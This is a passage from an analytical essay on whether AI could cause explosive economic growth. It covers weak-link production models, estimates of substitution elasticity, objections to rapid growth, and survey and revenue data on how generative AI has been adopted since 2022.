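Something similar may have happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of American business income paid for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Yet computing power has grown greatly, and a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

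### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists usually model bottlenecks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (average of *y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*σ* − 1)/*σ*</sup>)<sup>*σ*/(*σ* − 1)</sup>

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* that gets done and *Y* is total output, both measured relative to their starting levels. The elasticity, *σ*, describes how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When *σ* is zero, tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, as in the sandwich example. When it is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of any one task would make output unlimited. When it is between zero and 1, every task is a "weak link", because a shortage of it limits output no matter how much of the other tasks gets done.

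The formula is simplest when *σ* is 0.5, because both exponents are then −1:

*Y* = 1 ÷ (average of 1/*y<sub>i</sub>*)

If machines do 90 percent of tasks for free and without limit, 1/*y* is zero for those tasks and still 1 for the rest. The average of 1/*y* across all tasks is then 0.1, so output rises tenfold. If machines do only half of all tasks this way, the average is 0.5 and output doubles. Making 90 percent of tasks just ten times as productive multiplies output by 5.3, so much of the gain comes well before machines' productivity is unlimited.

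The cost disease follows from the same formula. If half of all tasks become nine times as productive, output rises by a factor of 1.8, and those tasks' share of spending drops from 50 percent to 10 percent.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to AI, using each activity's share of spending in place of its share of tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. With *σ* at 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by about 2 percent. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Output would rise by 50 percent with *σ* at 0.5, but by only about 19 percent with *σ* at 0.3, the value they prefer. (They print 18.)

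### When workers move to the remaining tasks

Those figures apply only if nothing else changes, which means the people whose work AI takes over add nothing to output afterwards. If they moved to the remaining jobs, the number of workers there would double. With *σ* at 0.3 and the same amount of capital, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out the general case. Let *f* be the share of tasks that people still have to do. If each worker stays at the same task, then

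highest possible output = (1/*f*)<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

If all the displaced workers move, each remaining task gets 1/*f* times as many people, so the limit is 1/*f* times as high:

highest possible output = (1/*f*)<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

The table gives both limits as multiples of the starting output.

| *σ* | Half of tasks left, workers stay | Half left, workers move | One in ten left, workers stay | One in ten left, workers move | One in twenty left, workers stay | One in twenty left, workers move |
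|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 215 | 2,150 | 1,090 | 21,700 |

Binder uses the fixed-proportions version of the model to defend his forecast of an industrial explosion. He argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks can move to the remaining one. He expects that engineers will probably have automated that task too by then.

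His arithmetic is right, and his assumption of fixed proportions is cautious. But the argument works only if nearly every displaced worker is able and willing to do the remaining work. If only a quarter of them could, the number of people doing it would rise less than sixfold. Workers would also have little time to retrain. Twentyfold growth is just over four doublings, so at Binder's rate of about one a year, 95 percent of the workforce would have to change jobs in little more than four years. That might be possible if the remaining work were cleaning or loading lorries, but not surgery.

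The argument also assumes that the remaining task takes a twentieth of all working time today. Forethought estimates that the number of manual workers would double while AI could do only cognitive work. This implies that manual work takes about half of working time today, which would allow output to double rather than grow twentyfold. Twentyfold growth also requires demand to grow twentyfold. Binder expects much of that demand to come from investors building more machines.

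Binder accepts that the cost disease is real and that babysitting would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. He replies that he is counting physical output rather than GDP, and a shortage of babysitters does not stop anyone from building factories. This is a good answer if the concern is military power, which depends on how many weapons a country can make, but a weaker one if the question is how much better off people would be, since they may want childcare more than extra televisions.

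### Weak links in models of growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 working paper. In their model, machines take over more and more human tasks, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential but hard to improve". According to Davidson, automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only for a while. To keep growth higher, firms have to automate a constant share of the remaining tasks every year. This would explain why a century of automation has not made rich economies grow faster. But the model also allows explosive growth if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

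Jones and Tonetti try to measure how fast automation has gone. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share of them machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. When machines do the automated tasks very cheaply and workers move to the others,

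yearly growth from automation ≈ share of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − *σ*)

With *σ* at 0.3, this gives 2.4 percent a year, enough to explain all of the 2.3 percent annual rise they find in the productivity of American labour. Getting 30 percent growth in the same way would require firms to automate about 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical pace.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs. This estimate depends heavily on the pace of automation as measured with ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace was half the measured one, the minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

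The paper then simulates two futures. In the slow one, machines keep improving at the same rate as they have across American business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. In the fast one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

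The two futures differ in how strongly growth feeds on itself. Higher output pays for more research, which improves machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output again. Jones and Tonetti's rough measure of this feedback is

*Φ* ≈ (yearly improvement of people + growth from automation) ÷ yearly growth of output

Growth explodes if *Φ* is above 1. In the model, people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year and output starts out growing at 3 percent. The slow future then has a *Φ* of (0.5 + 2.4) ÷ 3, or just under 1, and the fast one has a *Φ* of about 2. If *σ* were 0.5 instead of 0.3, even the slow future would have a *Φ* of 1.3. A small change in *σ*, which is uncertain, therefore moves the model from steady growth to an eventual, though possibly distant, explosion.

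Both futures start slowly because automating the last few tasks raises output most. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks each year, *σ* is 0.5, and workers move to the remaining tasks. Reducing the share of tasks done by people from 100 percent to 99 percent raises output by 2 percent. Going from 10 percent to 9 percent raises it by 23 percent, and going from 2 percent to 1 percent quadruples it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) likewise concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

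Critics mostly dispute how soon that will happen. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because its author expects automation much earlier than Jones does. The post gives 13 percent as the 2040 growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but their March 2026 draft gives just under 10 percent and warns that the numbers may change. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, by Davidson and others, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

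### Nine objections to explosive growth

Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, a rate that would double output about every two and a half years. He bases his case on the feedback behind Roodman's growth curve, in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas. This feedback stopped after about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that AI workers would restore it, because firms could use their output to build more AI workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many growth models and find that growth typically speeds up when capital can replace labour more easily.

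Davidson takes the weak-link objection seriously but does not think it rules out explosive growth. Firms might eventually automate every essential task, or reorganise their work so that they no longer need the tasks they cannot automate. Even partial automation could raise growth for a while. He puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at over 10 percent, multiplying a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. An appendix to the same report puts the chance of explosive growth at about 30 percent. In a survey he cites, every economist thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average below 5 percent a year until 2100, but the survey did not ask them to consider advanced AI.

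Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in general.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are so large that worldwide limits would be hard to maintain | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | Land and energy use could grow roughly a hundredfold | 10–33% |
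| Automation takes many decades | Growth would still be very fast near the end | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Output can rise a lot unless people must supervise a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Research becomes too difficult | More AI workers can raise output without new ideas | 1–10% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | The growth would matter even if nobody measured it | under 1% |
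| People prefer human-made goods and services | This probably applies to only 5–10 percent of tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | The limits are far away | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent and each had the middle probability in its range, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be about 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth higher, at about 50 percent, because they think the objections tend to be correlated. A high *σ*, for example, would weaken several of them at once. Very capable AI might also find ways around many different bottlenecks. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, one bad surprise, such as a very low *σ*, would strengthen several objections at once.

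They are somewhat too generous about partial automation. They calculate that output could still rise eightfold if people had to do a quarter of all tasks and *σ* were a third, and they suggest that this would be explosive growth if it took less than a decade. But growth would average 30 percent a year only if the eightfold rise happened within eight years. They also treat automated work as unlimited, though they concede that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million human-level workers at most. If AI added only nine times the work that people already do, output could rise at most tenfold even with full automation.

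The cost of an AI worker therefore also matters. In one of their models, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows by more than 30 percent a year, without any new technology, if a machine that can replace one worker costs no more than about $15,000. They estimate that such a machine would cost about that much at 2023 prices, excluding any robot body. If the human brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. Falling hardware prices would gradually make the $15,000 threshold easier to meet.

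### Which numbers decide the matter

Economists have estimated *σ* far more often than any other parameter in these models. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. In the table above, when people do one task in ten, the limit on output rises from 27 times at a *σ* of 0.3 to more than 2,000 times at 0.7.

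These studies measure how easily capital replaces labour, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another. Their estimates partly reflect firms giving workers' tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits for *σ*, while Erdil and Besiroglu use theirs as a direct guide to it. Jones and Tonetti have the better argument, and it points to slower growth. But firms can redesign their products and procedures given decades, so the long-run value of *σ* may be higher than studies of shorter periods suggest.

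The falling income share of computers is weaker evidence for a low *σ* than it appears. If *σ* were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, a tenfold rise in computing relative to total output would have cut their share of income by a factor of about 200. Since 2000, the share has fallen by less than a third. Either people kept finding new tasks for computers, as Jones and Tonetti's model implies, or computing replaces other inputs more easily than they assume.

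*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) objects to models that treat AI as a perfect substitute for labour, because such models need an elasticity far above existing estimates. But those estimates come from tractors, machine tools and computers, which could each do only some tasks. They measure how much a shortage of the remaining tasks limits output, not how many such tasks AI will leave. If AI and robots could do every task at a reasonable cost, all tasks could expand together, and a low *σ* would no longer hold back growth.

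The most important unknowns are therefore the share of tasks that AI cannot take over and how long it will take to automate the rest. Nobody has a good estimate of either. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have little information about the share, and Jones and Tonetti try several assumptions, including one in which people always keep a few percent of tasks and one in which machines eventually do everything. In their slow scenario, growth is almost identical under all of these assumptions for the next 75 years, so growth data could not show which one is right in time to be useful.

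## The spread of AI since 2022 as a test under way

Growth statistics may come too late to show which tasks AI will leave to people, but there are already four years of data on how quickly people and companies have adopted generative AI, systems that write text and computer code or make images. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made these systems popular, on 30 November 2022. Since then, adoption has been unusually quick but the measured gains in output are small, which could be how either a slow or a fast takeoff begins.

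### Where to start counting

Generative AI looks like one of the fastest technologies in history or one of the slowest, depending on which date counts as its invention. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. The table measures the time from that date and four later ones to two milestones. By August 2024, the first milestone, nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). In October 2026, the second, about a quarter of American firms were using some form of AI.

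| Starting point | Years until 40% of US adults had used it | Years until a quarter of US firms used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | 66 | 68 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 12 | 14 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI sells access to GPT-3, a language model, 2020 | 4 | 6 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 4 |

None of the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied went from invention to a fifth of peak use in less than 20 years. Generative AI has already passed that level, since 40 percent of adults use it and a fifth of its peak can't be more than 20 percent of adults. It took about as long as the car if we count from the perceptron, but far less time than any of the 13 if we count from the transformer.

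Dating AI from 2012 or 2017 is easier to defend if one follows Gross and colleagues, who dated solar power from the first practical silicon cell. But those dates leave out half a century in which slow computers held back neural networks. The launch of ChatGPT is a fair starting point only for comparisons with other product launches.

### Users, revenue and data centres

IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, lists OpenAI's announced figures for weekly ChatGPT users: 100 million in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. The number more than tripled in the year to October 2025 but grew by only half over the next year. OpenAI said that 200 million of the new users arrived in just two months, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In December 2026 the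 company still gave the total as more than 1.2 billion. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that over 100 million people were paying, or about one user in twelve, though nobody outside OpenAI has audited any of these figures.

Revenue is harder to inflate because customers have to pay it. The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public in November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. American rules require an auditor to check the annual figures in a prospectus but usually not those for part of a year. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts second-quarter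 revenue at $11.6 billion, and Mediasat reports $17 billion for the third quarter. Mediasat also quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying her company takes in $10 billion a quarter, another unaudited figure.

(The headlines about the prospectus were mostly about a loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, puts it at $80.7 billion for the half-year. About $72 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $0.7 billion.)

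Together the two companies were taking in about $108 billion a year, or roughly a third of 1 percent of American output. If their revenue doubled in a year, it would add at most about a third of a percentage point to growth, since many customers are abroad and much of the money goes to suppliers. These businesses have grown far faster than steam or electric power ever did, but they are still too small to change a national economy much by themselves.

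Spending on data centres is several times larger. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 percent from 2025, though not all of it is for AI. Construction counts towards output as it happens, so a data-centre boom can raise growth before the computers make anyone more productive. The boom can also stop. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares that October, as investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off quickly.

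### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function, which brought in firms that used AI only for tasks such as marketing or bookkeeping. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plots the two series separately. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI by September 2025 ranged from 7 to 13 percent across size groups. The new series starts well above that, so joining the two would show a sudden surge that came mostly from the change in wording.

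On the broader question, the share of all firms that reported using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent by 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Its chart marks a rewording, so even these two figures may not be exactly comparable.

If they are, they imply a speed of adoption. The ratio of users to non-users rose from 0.209 to 0.326 in about 0.88 years, so on a logistic curve

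*r* = ln(0.326 ÷ 0.209) ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.5

At that rate, the share of firms using AI would take about nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, reaching 90 percent in about 2033. Changes in the world's main energy source have taken roughly ten times as long. But the calculation uses only two data points and assumes that every firm will eventually use AI.

Other surveys find much higher use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports the results of a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had attended the bank's training programme for small businesses.

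| Survey | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all US employers | Any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, 250 or more employees | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, former trainees | The firm uses AI | 86% |
| Goldman Sachs, former trainees | AI is fully part of core operations | 15% |

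The Census figure is the best guide to American business as a whole, because most employers are small and people who sign up for business training are probably keener than average on new tools. The last row matters more for growth. Within one group of firms, 86 percent reported using AI, but only 15 percent reported building the business around it.

### Comparison with the personal computer and the internet

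Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked Americans in nationally representative surveys whether they used generative AI, then compared the answers with older data on computers and the internet. The Harvard Gazette reports that 20 percent of people were using the internet two years after its mass-market launch, and the same share were using a personal computer after three years. Generative AI reached almost 40 percent in under two years.

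At work the gap is much smaller. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28 percent of workers used generative AI on the job after two years, compared with 25 percent for the personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981. Generative AI's lead therefore comes largely from use at home. In a working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming concluded that generative AI had spread through workplaces as fast as the personal computer. By the published version, they had raised their estimate of weekly use at work from 23 to 27 percent and concluded that generative AI had spread faster.

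Generative AI's lead over personal computers also looks larger if both are counted from their first sale. Personal computers were first sold in 1974, so 1984 was ten years after that date. Counting generative AI from its first sale in 2020 adds only two years.

But a count of users gives equal weight to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and someone who works with it all day. A business that paid well over a thousand dollars for a computer in 1981 had good reason to use it often, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free on a phone they already own. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use among Americans at 62 percent in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 15 percent of people, used it every day.

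Bick, Blandin and Deming also estimated that AI assisted between 1 and 7 percent of all working hours in late 2024. No comparable estimate exists for computers in 1984, so nobody can say whether generative AI spread faster than computers did when measured in hours.

Use has probably deepened since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks the longer they have had it. But the Stanford lab lists conflicting surveys of use at work, with two showing it rising towards half of workers and one showing it falling.

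### From more activity to more output

Workers in Bick, Blandin and Deming's surveys said AI saved them time equal to 1.4 percent of all hours worked. If they had spent all of that time producing more, output per hour would have been about 1.4 percent higher than without AI. That would be a one-time rise spread over two years, rather than 1.4 percent every year. Workers may also misjudge how much time they save, or use it to take longer breaks.

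Programming is where AI has advanced furthest, and even there much of the gain disappears before it reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Before a release, someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If coding takes a share *s* of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, then

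releases compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

A 30 percent increase fits an *s* of about 0.36. If that is right, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent, until AI or better organisation sped up the other work. This is the weak-link argument applied to one industry. Demand may be a further limit, since downloads stayed flat and people may not have wanted the additional software.

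Company accounts show a similar gap. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Competition could explain part of this, since when every firm cuts its costs, the savings tend to go to customers as lower prices.

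Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the Goldman Sachs survey, by contrast, 93 percent of owners who used AI said it had a positive impact. An owner can truthfully report a positive impact after saving a few hours on paperwork, which is too little to show up in a firm's productivity.

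The national figures are just as hard to interpret. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, and by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019. The average between 2007 and 2019 was 1.5 percent.

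The period behind that improvement of 0.7 points a year includes three years before ChatGPT existed, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. One good quarter is weak evidence, because the quarterly figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them. In manufacturing, where an industrial takeoff would have to appear, output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter.

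These figures rule out a large effect so far, but they are equally consistent with the bottom of a J-curve and with a technology of modest value.

### The case that diffusion will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, make the leading case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. They separate new AI methods from products that use them and from the adoption of those products, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each. Even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, they argue, product development and adoption would slow the effect on the economy.

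Safety is one limit on the spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

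A second limit is that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them, and mistakes in the real world do damage. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than twenty years to develop because developers could not let them crash freely. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn on the job separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

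Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument, which resembles Baumol's, is that tasks lose much of their value when machines do them cheaply. They expect people to move to other work, and a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results.

These arguments explain the current data well, but some are weaker than others. The evidence on safety comes from medicine, criminal justice and driving, where one error can ruin a life, which is not true of most office work. The essay also cites the slow electrification of factories, but companies can adopt software without waiting for old buildings to wear out.

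Progress in AI itself does little to test the theory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that readers who came to favor their view because GPT-5 disappointed them had probably misunderstood it. An impressive new model would not refute the theory either; only large economic effects soon after a capability appears would do that.

### Why an AI worker might need less reorganisation

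The best reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are all tools, which people had to learn to use and organise their work around. An AI that could do a whole job would do much of the adjusting itself. It could read the company's manuals, ask colleagues how things are done and use the same software as everyone else. Companies already know how to hire new staff, which is why Binder compares AI workers to skilled recruits. If existing firms were slow to change, new ones could start with AI workers and no old procedures.

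Critics of the essay have developed parts of this reply. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the possibility that an AI that became extremely good at tasks such as coding would pick up general skills, and could then master other work with little real-world practice. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison, because people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and it is not clear what they would move to if AI replaced mental work too. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that diffusion will be slow and objects mainly that the essay understates how large the eventual change could be, so it does not support the case for a fast takeoff.

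Some products are already moving in this direction. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously and act without waiting for a request. According to Mediasat, each has its own cloud computer and can sign in to websites with the user's permission, and OpenAI plans to give each one an email address. They work with accounts and software people already have, but the user must still approve every payment.

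Spending by existing customers is better evidence that some organisations can absorb AI quickly. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, which means customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Companies do not usually increase their spending that fast if each step requires years of reorganisation. But these customers may have begun with the easiest uses, and the prospectus does not show what they gained from the spending.

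The reply depends on how far people can trust AI to work unsupervised. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has dictated his writing to speech-recognition software since 1997. Inc. Russia reports that he still had to reread every letter when he used a version advertised as 99 percent accurate, because the remaining 1 percent could change the meaning. If the software gets each word right 99 percent of the time, a 300-word letter has about a 5 percent chance of having no errors. At 99.99 percent, the chance is 97 percent, and nobody would bother to check most letters.

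An improvement of less than one percentage point could therefore remove most of the human work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present, in which impressive systems save little time because people have to check them. But their forecast could still fail, because adoption might speed up sharply once systems were reliable enough that checking was no longer worthwhile. That would happen at different times for letters, software and surgery, which would spread out the effect on the economy.

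Narayanan has since qualified his claim, saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is right "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan add that replacing people is a choice of research direction, and that some businesses have turned towards AI that assists staff after disappointing attempts at full automation.

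### What each side expects by the early 2030s

Acemoglu has made the most explicit forecast that AI's economic effect will be slow. In 2024 he estimated that AI would be able to automate simple office tasks making up about 20 percent of American work. Based on how electricity and computers spread, he assumed that firms would automate a quarter of those tasks within ten years, or 5 percent of all work, which would raise GDP by about 1.5 percent. Inc. Russia reports that he stands by this forecast, though he calls it approximate and admits that AI has improved faster than he expected.

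Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted in May 2026 that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Kapoor and Narayanan responded a year later in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that such rapid losses were unlikely, citing the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was still below 5 percent.

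| Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative economic effects arrive gradually | over decades |
| Acemoglu | AI does 5% of work and adds 1.5% to GDP | 2034 |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Productivity at their firms rises 1.4%, employment falls 0.7% | about 2029 |
| Suleyman | AI matches people at most professional tasks | November 2027 at the latest |
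| Amodei | Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear | 2030 at the latest |

Both predictions could come true, because Suleyman's is about what AI can do and Acemoglu's is about what firms will have done with it. Suleyman has also softened his tone and, according to Inc. Russia, now calls fears of job loss exaggerated.

The gains in the slow forecasts would be nearly invisible in national statistics. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, and the executives expect about half a point, both well within the ordinary ups and downs of productivity. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, output growth passes 6 percent by 2030. Several years of growth near that level would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI has met Suleyman's standard by 2030 but growth is still around 2 percent, the delay will be in adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor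 expect. If AI has not met the standard by then, the claim that AI workers need little reorganisation will still be untested.
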